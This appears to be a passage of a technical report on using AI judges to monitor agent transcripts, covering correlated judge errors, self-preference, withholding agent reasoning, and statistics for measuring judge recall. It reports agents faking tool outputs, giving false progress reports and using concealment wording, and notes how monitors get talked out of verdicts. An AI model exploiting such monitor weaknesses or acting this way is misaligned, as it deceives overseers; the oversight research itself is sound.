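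Hossain and colleagues found highly correlated errors among much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety training dataset, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

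On RewardBench, choosing a judge from another developer gave almost no protection against shared errors. Top models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between these top models and small open-weight models such as Llama-3.1-8B was much lower, at 0.07.

Wrong labels could account for part of the high correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is counted as making the same error. Suppose two judges make independent errors on 5% of pairs, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Both judges will appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted some labels and found that the correlation barely changed, but they tested this on the small open-weight judges, which make so many real errors that a few wrong labels have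 little effect.

The problem persists even with better labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 questions that 100 people had each answered. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions, and on 29 of these (9%) most people had chosen a different one. Unanimous answers from independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong.

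Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language model judges with cheaper, specialized grading models and reports that the two types also make correlated errors. Possible causes include shared training data and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed but no judge was given.

### Panels of judges

If two judges share many of their mistakes, a larger panel will probably share them as well. One way to measure this is the effective number of judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the size of the panel and ρ is the average error correlation. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise the effective number above 1/0.391, or about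 2.6.

On Kohli's three datasets, a majority vote was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% of the time. A developer wouldn't know in advance which judge is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice. But a large panel isn't much safer than a small one, since five judges provided 90% of the information that all nine did.

More varied panels sometimes do better. On the safety pairs, Hossain and colleagues found that a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68.0% of the time, below the three models' average of 71%. A panel of six top models and five small open-weight ones reached 71.3%, although its members averaged only 67%. On RewardBench, however, the three top models did better than the mixed panel (93.3% compared with 91.5%).

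A majority can also outvote the judges that flagged a problem. In another part of the study, the majority of ten open-weight judges was wrong on 319 RewardBench pairs. Removing one group of judges with similar errors would have corrected the majority on 104 of these pairs.

Safety reviewers can investigate a transcript if any judge flags it, rather than requiring a majority vote. If three judges each have 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, a majority vote catches 89.6% of violations and flags 0.7% of clean transcripts. Acting on any flag catches 99.2% of violations but flags 14.3% of clean transcripts. Correlated errors would shrink both the gain in recall and the increase in false alarms.

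### Panels that judge safety

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested panels of judges on safety verdicts. Trained annotators chose the safer answer in each of 2,303 pairs of chatbot answers on topics such as child sexual abuse, self-harm and misinformation. Eleven judges from five families (Llama, Claude, GPT, Command R and Mistral) then judged the same pairs. The best single judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed with the annotators 71% of the time, and the three panels did so 70–71% of the time.

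They also checked whether superficial features, which they call artifacts, affected the verdicts. In one test, they added an apology and a refusal to the start of an answer, left the rest unchanged, and asked judges to compare the two versions. A harmful answer therefore still contained the same harmful content after the refusal. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic version safer.

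In a more realistic test, judges compared one model's answers, all with the apology added, with another model's. The apologizing model's win rate rose by up to 15 percentage points. Eight of the eleven judges, from four of the five families, clearly preferred apologies, so a panel drawn from those four families would share this bias. The order of the answers had a larger effect, shifting win rates by up to 29 points.

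The most resistant panel combined Command R Plus, which apologies hardly affected, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which had opposite biases about the order of answers. These biases partly canceled out, but apologies and order still affected the panel's verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the panel's members after seeing their results on the same tests, so the panel might do worse on new data. The judges also date from 2024, and newer ones may be more resistant.

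*CAREBench*, the child-safety benchmark, uses a newer panel of judges from three model families. On answers labeled by parents, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found a kappa of 0.55 between the panel and the parents, about the same as the 0.525 between two parents. But the weights that best matched the human labels let one developer's model, Claude Opus 4.6, nearly decide the result alone.

### One rubric, two interpretations

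Two judges can also disagree because they interpret the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checks whether it treats them equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models on 1,350 pairs. Anthropic then had Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample.

Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of the even-handedness verdicts and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The models' agreement doesn't show that their verdicts are right.

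The difference between families was clearer in the overall scores. For even-handedness, the scores Sonnet 4.5 gave the tested models had a correlation above 0.99 with Opus 4.1's scores and 0.86 with GPT-5's. With only six models, one large disagreement can lower a correlation considerably.

The largest disagreement was over Meta's Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite but avoided the request, or when one side got a much better argument. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Under the published definition, even-handed answers have similar depth and evidence on both sides, so Claude's interpretation seems closer to it. GPT-5, the outside judge, was more lenient here, although Anthropic did the investigation itself and could not match the two judges' cutoffs exactly.

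Anthropic's scores also show no obvious favoritism by Sonnet 4.5, which scored Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) slightly higher than Opus 4.1 (95%) and itself (94%). Using a judge from a second model family was useful mainly because it revealed an ambiguity in the rubric.

### Hiding the author

Removing the author's name does very little, because a judge can still respond to an answer's style or content. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges favored their own unlabeled answers even though they were told not to guess who wrote each one.

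In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to hide the writing style as well. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and give a short reason for each answer. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's. The most important cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

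In the lightest version, another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. These are the results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Chose the other model's correct answer, original text | With two synonyms | Recognized its own answer, original text | With two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
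| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

All four judges improved, but only by 3 to 7 points, and three of them still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The new wording probably didn't just make the answers worse, because human annotators saw no difference in quality and judges reacted less to the same changes in other models' answers.

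Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition, but that doesn't easily explain why Mistral Small improved the most, since it had almost never recognized its own answers. The synonyms may instead have made the text less predictable to the judge, which would fit the familiarity account. But familiarity isn't the whole explanation either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges still favored their own code when the comparison was limited to the text they found most predictable.

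Some of the apparent bias may not have been favoritism. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the reading test with their Evaluator Quality Baseline. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chose their own wrong answers 30.0% and 33.5% of the time, but they chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Only Llama 4 Scout favored its own, by 6.5 points. Hiding the author can't remove favoritism from the other two models, because they showed none.

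Rewording can also do harm, because it makes a judge less likely to choose its own answer even when that answer is right. Across all cases where exactly one answer was correct, six of the nine judges became more accurate with the synonyms, but DeepSeek-V3 became 2.8 points less accurate.

Mahbub and Feng then had each judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words, so that both answers would have the same style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose. They attribute this to judges choosing the answer they agreed with once the style was the same. Another possibility is that judges weaken arguments they disagree with when rewriting them. In either case, changing the style doesn't correct a judge's mistaken belief.

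For code, an outside model changed the programming style without changing what the program did. Llama-3.3-70B then chose GPT-4o's correct program over its own incorrect one 50% of the time, up from 39%. Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 37%. These figures come from small samples.

An agent's transcript is harder to reword than a short answer. Changing a command or a file name can misrepresent what the agent did, and the exact words may be evidence. If an agent writes that one method would be "less suspicious", a rewriting model might change this to "simpler" and remove the sign of concealment. A developer would need to keep the original and check that the new version still shows the violation.

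### Withholding the agent's reasoning

Another option is to show the judge only the agent's actions, without its explanation. This can stop the agent from talking the judge out of a correct verdict. In Anthropic's test, for example, a monitor caught far more of an attack when it could not see the agent's reasoning.

Mahbub and Feng found some evidence that explanations can influence a verdict independently of the answer they support. When they attached a judge's own explanation to the other model's correct choice, the three strongest judges became more likely to accept that choice. A judge from the agent's family might therefore be especially likely to accept the agent's excuses, because they resemble its own explanations. The experiment used reading questions, so it only suggests what might happen with excuses for violations.

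Withholding an agent's reasoning from the judge may remove the only evidence of intent. If an agent reports that all tests pass when two failed, its reasoning may show whether it lied or misread the output. Rules about unauthorized actions depend less on intent, so a judge can often apply them without the reasoning.

The agent's messages to the user should stay in the transcript in any case, because they may be the violation. A judge can't detect a false progress report if the developer has removed it.

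A developer could run the judge twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and keep the flags from both runs. The reasoning could then add flags but not cancel them. In Anthropic's test, this would probably have caught both the attack that the judge excused because of the reasoning and the one that the reasoning revealed. But it would double the number of transcripts to read, and it could cause many false alarms on tasks such as authorized hacking exercises, where the agent's instructions and reasoning explain why an action was allowed. The judge should therefore see the task's permissions in both runs, preferably from the developer's records rather than the agent's account.

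### Why keep a judge from the same family?

A same-family judge may understand an agent better than a judge from another family. *Looking Inward* (2025), by Binder, Chua and colleagues, tested whether models can predict their own behavior. They trained one model to predict its own answers in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's answers using the same record of its behavior. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests it had some information about itself that wasn't in the training data.

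The study found this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. Predicting an action is also different from judging it, since a model might correctly predict that it would guess a password and still judge that acceptable. The study doesn't show that a model can predict the behavior of other models in its family equally well. It does give a reason to ask the agent's own model what it would do in a similar situation, and to test the answer instead of trusting it.

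A same-family judge is often the most capable judge allowed to read confidential logs. If it and an outside judge read the same transcripts without seeing each other's verdicts, people can examine the cases where the two disagree. When the same-family judge passes a transcript that the outside judge flags, the cause may be leniency or a better understanding of what the agent was doing. People also need to check some of the transcripts that both judges pass, because a violation that both miss never shows up as a disagreement.

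## How many transcripts do people need to check?

The transcripts a judge has flagged are the obvious ones for people to check, because there are relatively few of them and the reviewer already knows what to look for. Reading them measures the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are real violations. It doesn't measure recall, because the violations the judge missed are in the transcripts it didn't flag.

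A developer can raise precision by making the judge more lenient. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 AI judges that monitor a company's AI tools for schools. False alarms overwhelmed the company's analysts, so the company softened the rubrics, changed some of the judge models, and required repeated runs to agree before raising a flag. Precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. Changes like these can also hide real failures, so Russell tested the judges on a synthetic set of extreme failures, and the judges caught them all. That test helps guard against missing the worst cases, but it doesn't measure how many subtler failures the judges miss.

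### No violations in 300 transcripts

Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts. People read a random 100 of the flagged ones and confirm 60 violations, so about 600 of the 1,000 flags are correct. They then read a random 300 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts and find no violations. That sample is too small to show that the judge misses almost nothing.

If a share *r* of the unflagged transcripts contained violations, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for *r* = 1%. A rate much above 1% is therefore unlikely, but any lower rate fits the result well. This 1% limit is the 95% upper bound, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts read. If 1% of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts contained violations, a judge that caught 600 would have missed 990, for a recall of only 38%.

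More reading lowers the bound slowly. The last column uses the earlier estimate of five hours per transcript:

| Unflagged transcripts read, all clean | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations the judge may have missed | Lowest plausible recall | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 990 | 38% | 1,500 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 297 | 67% | 5,000 hours |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 149 | 80% | 10,000 hours |
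| 4,500 | 0.07% | 66 | 90% | 22,500 hours |

For comparison, Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts in the Mythos 5.1 assessment. Ten thousand hours is about five years of full-time work.

The table also assumes that people recognize every violation they read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* how many transcripts people need to read, which few published audits do. They built AI judges, which they call scanners, to search transcripts for flaws in the tests themselves, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. They assumed that a person catches 80% of the flaws and a scanner 50%. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, a person would need to read about 75 transcripts without finding a flaw, and a scanner about 120.

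Both numbers come from dividing 3 by the product of the violation rate and the reader's recall (3/(0.05 × 0.8) = 75). If the reader again catches 80% of violations, finding none in 300 transcripts rules out only violation rates above 1.25%. So the judge in the example may have missed about 1,240 violations, which would put its recall at 33%.

### Correcting the flag rate

If a developer knows how often its judge errs, it can work back from the flag rate to the true violation rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

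*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1)/(recall + specificity − 1)

Here *p* is the true violation rate, and *q* is the share of all transcripts that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of clean transcripts that the judge does not flag, or 1 minus the false-positive rate.

For example, suppose a judge with 80% recall and 99% specificity flags 2.0% of transcripts. The formula gives an estimated true rate of (0.02 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01/0.79, or 1.27%, so about half of the judge's flags are false alarms.

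Now suppose the judge's recall falls to 60% and the true rate stays at 1.27%. The flag rate drops only from 2.0% to 1.75%, because the false alarms don't change. A batch of 10,000 transcripts would have about 175 flags instead of 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who tracks only the flag rate could therefore fail to notice that the judge has lost a quarter of its recall.

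The correction is also very sensitive to specificity when violations are rare. If the real specificity is 98.5% instead of 99%, a flag rate of 2.0% corresponds to a violation rate of 0.64%, half the earlier estimate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty about the judge in the confidence interval. They estimate specificity from *m*₀ transcripts that people have labeled clean, and recall from *m*₁ transcripts in which people have found a violation. With *n* transcripts in the main set, *S* for specificity and *R* for recall, the standard error is approximately:

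√[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁] / (*R* + *S* − 1)

Suppose the judge in the example has read 100,000 transcripts, and people have labeled 1,000 clean ones and 100 violations. The 95% interval is then 1.27% plus or minus 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 0.5% to 2.1%. A developer that ignored the uncertainty about the judge would report plus or minus 0.1 points.

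Uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 95% of the variance here, so labeling more clean transcripts would narrow the interval most. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten labels of each kind, to decide which kind to collect more of. This is efficient for estimating the overall rate, but testing whether a judge is lenient toward its own family requires many violations from each family, and this method wouldn't supply them when violations are rare.

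### A separate recall for each family

Suppose two families both have a true violation rate of 1.27%, and the judge has 80% recall for the outside family but 60% for its own. The flag rates are 2.0% and 1.75%, so the judge's family looks about an eighth safer. If the developer measured recall only on the outside family and corrects both flag rates with the 80% figure, the corrected rates are 1.27% and 0.95%, and the judge's family looks a quarter safer. The gap widens because the correction removes the false alarms that partly hid the judge's leniency, without correcting for the leniency itself.

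*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this mistake with answers to exam questions. Two judges graded answers by two small models, and Fiedler measured *J*, the denominator of the correction formula, separately for each model. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

| Subject | Judge | *J* on answers by Gemma 3 12B | *J* on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
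|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, the Gemma judge was far worse at grading another Gemma model than at grading Qwen. The Mistral judge, which is related to neither model, had a gap almost as large, so the cause was probably something about the Gemma answers that made them hard to grade, rather than same-family leniency. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it grades, even with no reason to suspect favoritism.

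When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, the correction ranked them in the wrong order in the harder subject, and the confidence interval excluded the correct order. The error from sharing these rates grows as *J* shrinks, because the formula divides by *J*.

Error rates can also vary with the length of the transcript. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges deciding whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognized 84–88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of the transcripts, but 18–48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs also tend to involve harder tasks. But if recall for violations falls in a similar way, a model with longer runs will look safer than one with shorter runs, whatever model family the judge comes from.

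Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed violations per family are enough to estimate recall to within roughly 8 points. That would reveal a fall from 80% to 60%, but smaller effects need more data. If the average same-family effect in the child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* applied to recall, recall would fall from 80% to about 74%. Detecting that difference reliably would take around 700 confirmed violations from each family. At a violation rate of 1.27%, people would have to read about 55,000 random transcripts per family to find them.

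### Prediction-powered inference

A developer that only wants the violation rate doesn't need to know the judge's recall. In prediction-powered inference, the judge reads every transcript, people read a random sample, and the two sets of verdicts combine into one estimate. A refined version called PPI++, in the form Fiedler uses, works like this:

estimate = *h* + λ(*q*_all − *q*_sample)

*h* is the share of the sample in which people found a violation. *q*_all is the share of all transcripts that the judge flagged, and *q*_sample is the share of the sample that it flagged. λ controls how much weight the judge's labels get, and is set to the value that makes the estimate as precise as possible.

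Suppose people read 2,000 random transcripts and find violations in 1.4%. The judge flagged 2.2% of the same sample but 2.0% of all transcripts. The sample therefore has, by chance, a higher share of flagged transcripts than the full set, and probably a higher share of violations too. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 1.4% + 0.5 × (2.0% − 2.2%) = 1.3%.

A judge's leniency toward models in its own family doesn't bias this estimate. If the judge passes some of their violations, people still find those violations in the sample at their true rate. The judge's verdicts become less informative, so the interval gets wider. But a sample from one model can't be used for another, so people have to read a new sample for every new model.

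People can also use the judge's flags to choose which transcripts to read. Violations are much more common among flagged transcripts, so it makes sense to read a larger share of those and give each one less weight. In the first example, people read 1 in 10 flagged transcripts and 1 in 330 unflagged ones, so a violation in a flagged transcript counts as 10, and one in an unflagged transcript would count as 330.

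These approximate 95% margins are for a true rate of 1.27%, a judge with 99% specificity, and 2,000 human readings:

| Method | Judge with 80% recall | Judge with 60% recall |
|---|---|---|
| People read a random sample, no judge | ±0.49 points | ±0.49 points |
| Random sample combined with the judge (PPI++) | ±0.38 points | ±0.42 points |
| Extra readings of flagged transcripts, with weights | ±0.26 points | ±0.35 points |

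Ameur and colleagues tested a more general version, in which each transcript has its own known chance of being read by a person. In their partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting the judge's verdicts with one set of average error rates produced estimated success rates that were off by up to 24.5 points. This method never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random human checks, the largest average error was below 0.3 points. They recommend these checks as the default for anyone who can afford human labels.

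Checking the interval after every reading and stopping once the result looks decisive makes the interval less reliable. In one simulation, ordinary 95% intervals, recalculated after each of up to 3,000 runs, contained the true value at every check only 53.5% of the time. A developer should fix the number of readings in advance or use a wider type of interval that allows for repeated checks.

The judge's recall is hard to measure even with good sampling. In the last row of the table, about 1,700 of the 2,000 readings would be of unflagged transcripts, where people would expect to find only four violations. Finding four would be consistent with any recall from about 63% to 94%.

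### Where missed violations are most likely

To find more of the judge's misses, people have to read the unflagged transcripts most likely to contain violations. If the judge gives scores from 0 to 10 and flags everything from 6 up, a transcript with a 5 is a better candidate than one with a 0. Ameur and colleagues derive a sampling rule in which the chance that a person reads a transcript is proportional to √(*m*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the estimated probability of a violation. A transcript with a 50% probability is then about five times as likely to be read as one with a 1% probability. They also give every transcript a minimum chance of being read, because a confident judge can be wrong.

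*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorts outputs into groups by a model's stated confidence, samples randomly within each group, and weights the groups by size. Because of the random sampling and weighting, inaccurate scores from the judge make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

High-stakes transcripts warrant extra human checks even when the judge is confident, because a single missed violation could do serious harm. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling rare but critical cases at a higher rate. It also suggests looking at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones, and at runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

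A second judge gives people another place to look. In this invented example, a same-family judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts, as before, and an outside judge reads them too:

| Same-family judge | Outside judge | Transcripts | Read by people | Violations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 600 | 60 | 51 | 510 |
| Flags | Passes | 400 | 80 | 18 | 90 |
| Passes | Flags | 900 | 150 | 40 | 240 |
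| Passes | Passes | 98,100 | 300 | 0 | 0 to 980 |

Based on the 150 readings in the third row, we estimate that the same-family judge missed about 240 violations. The judge caught 600 of at least 840, so its recall is at most about 71%. Reading 300 random unflagged transcripts could not show that recall is this low.

We can also compare the two judges without knowing how many violations both missed. The same-family judge caught 600 and the outside judge 750, so the first has 80% of the second's recall whether the last row contains no violations or 980. To learn whether same-family leniency is the cause, the developer can repeat the exercise on agents from a third family. If the ratio is still about 80%, the first judge is more lenient or less capable in general. If it rises to about 100%, the first judge probably does worse on its own family's violations, through leniency or a shared blind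 spot.

Each judge's absolute recall still depends on the last row. If that row contained 980 violations, the same-family judge's recall would be 33%, and we can't assume it contains few, because judges' errors are often correlated. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's October guidance on auditing judges recommends running at least two different models on the same output and comparing their verdicts. Google says this can expose a deteriorating judge without immediate human review, but it works only when one judge deteriorates and the other doesn't. Google also recommends repeated runs and chance-corrected comparisons with human experts. Lagonsin doesn't say how many transcripts people should read.

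The weights can change a scanner's estimated recall a great deal. Mohl and colleagues aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, and their human reviews of the test set totaled 742. One scanner, based on GPT-5.4, looked for tasks that didn't clearly specify the answer format. It caught 14 of the 20 cases that people confirmed, or 70%. With weights, its recall was only 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%, because people had read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts, so each miss represented many more transcripts than each catch. Even with this design, Mohl and colleagues had trouble reaching their target of 100 confirmed flaws.

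### What human readers miss

All these methods rely on the human labels being correct. Mohl and colleagues caution that their own labels may miss some flaws, and report that some of the flaws their scanners found would have been difficult or impossible for reviewers to spot without help. Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as a flaw and settled ambiguous cases as a group.

Some verdicts require expertise that neither the scanner nor an ordinary reader has. In CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research, some software packages are missing on purpose, and installing them is part of the task. A reader who doesn't know this will mistake the missing packages for a broken environment, as the GPT-5.4 scanner often did.

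Showing reviewers the AI's verdict saves time but may anchor them to it. In the audit by Mohl and colleagues, five reviewers graded the development transcripts without seeing the scanners' output, while reviewers of the test transcripts saw it. The scanners agreed with people more on the test set in seven of eight comparisons. For unclear answer formats, the GPT-5.4 scanner's weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more, rose from 0.19 on the development set to 0.74 on the test set.

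We would normally expect the opposite, because Mohl and colleagues had tuned the scanners on the development set. Anchoring is one possible explanation, but the comparison can't establish it because the two sets covered different benchmarks and used different sampling. Reviewers could record a verdict before seeing the AI's findings, then record any change afterward. They would still get the AI's help, and the records would show how often it changes their verdicts.

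METR ran into a harder version of this problem when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Its AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. To check a claim, the investigators had to interpret an agent's message or a fragment of its reasoning, which made little sense without a lot of context. They didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several of the twelve searches.

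The investigators read many parts of the transcripts, including some chosen at random, but the AI analysts had selected most of these parts, so this was close to checking only what the AI analysts had flagged. One search found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of their own tool calls, but it missed a case the investigators already knew about, involving the agent that had started the message board. Faked outputs also make transcripts harder for people to check, because those parts don't show what really happened.

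People can save time by reading only part of each transcript. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. If a partial reading takes an hour instead of five and catches 40% of violations instead of 80%, the same 1,500 hours cover 1,500 transcripts. If all of them look clean, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.5%, compared with 1.25% for 300 full readings. But this bound doesn't apply to violations that happen only in the middle of a run, because no number of partial readings would find them.

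The 40% and 80% are assumptions, and a developer should measure the actual figures. The developer could mix transcripts with known violations into the reviewers' pile and count how many they catch, much as Russell tested the school company's judges. The known violations should include some that people found by accident or after an incident, because reviewers may do much better on violations the developer knew how to invent.
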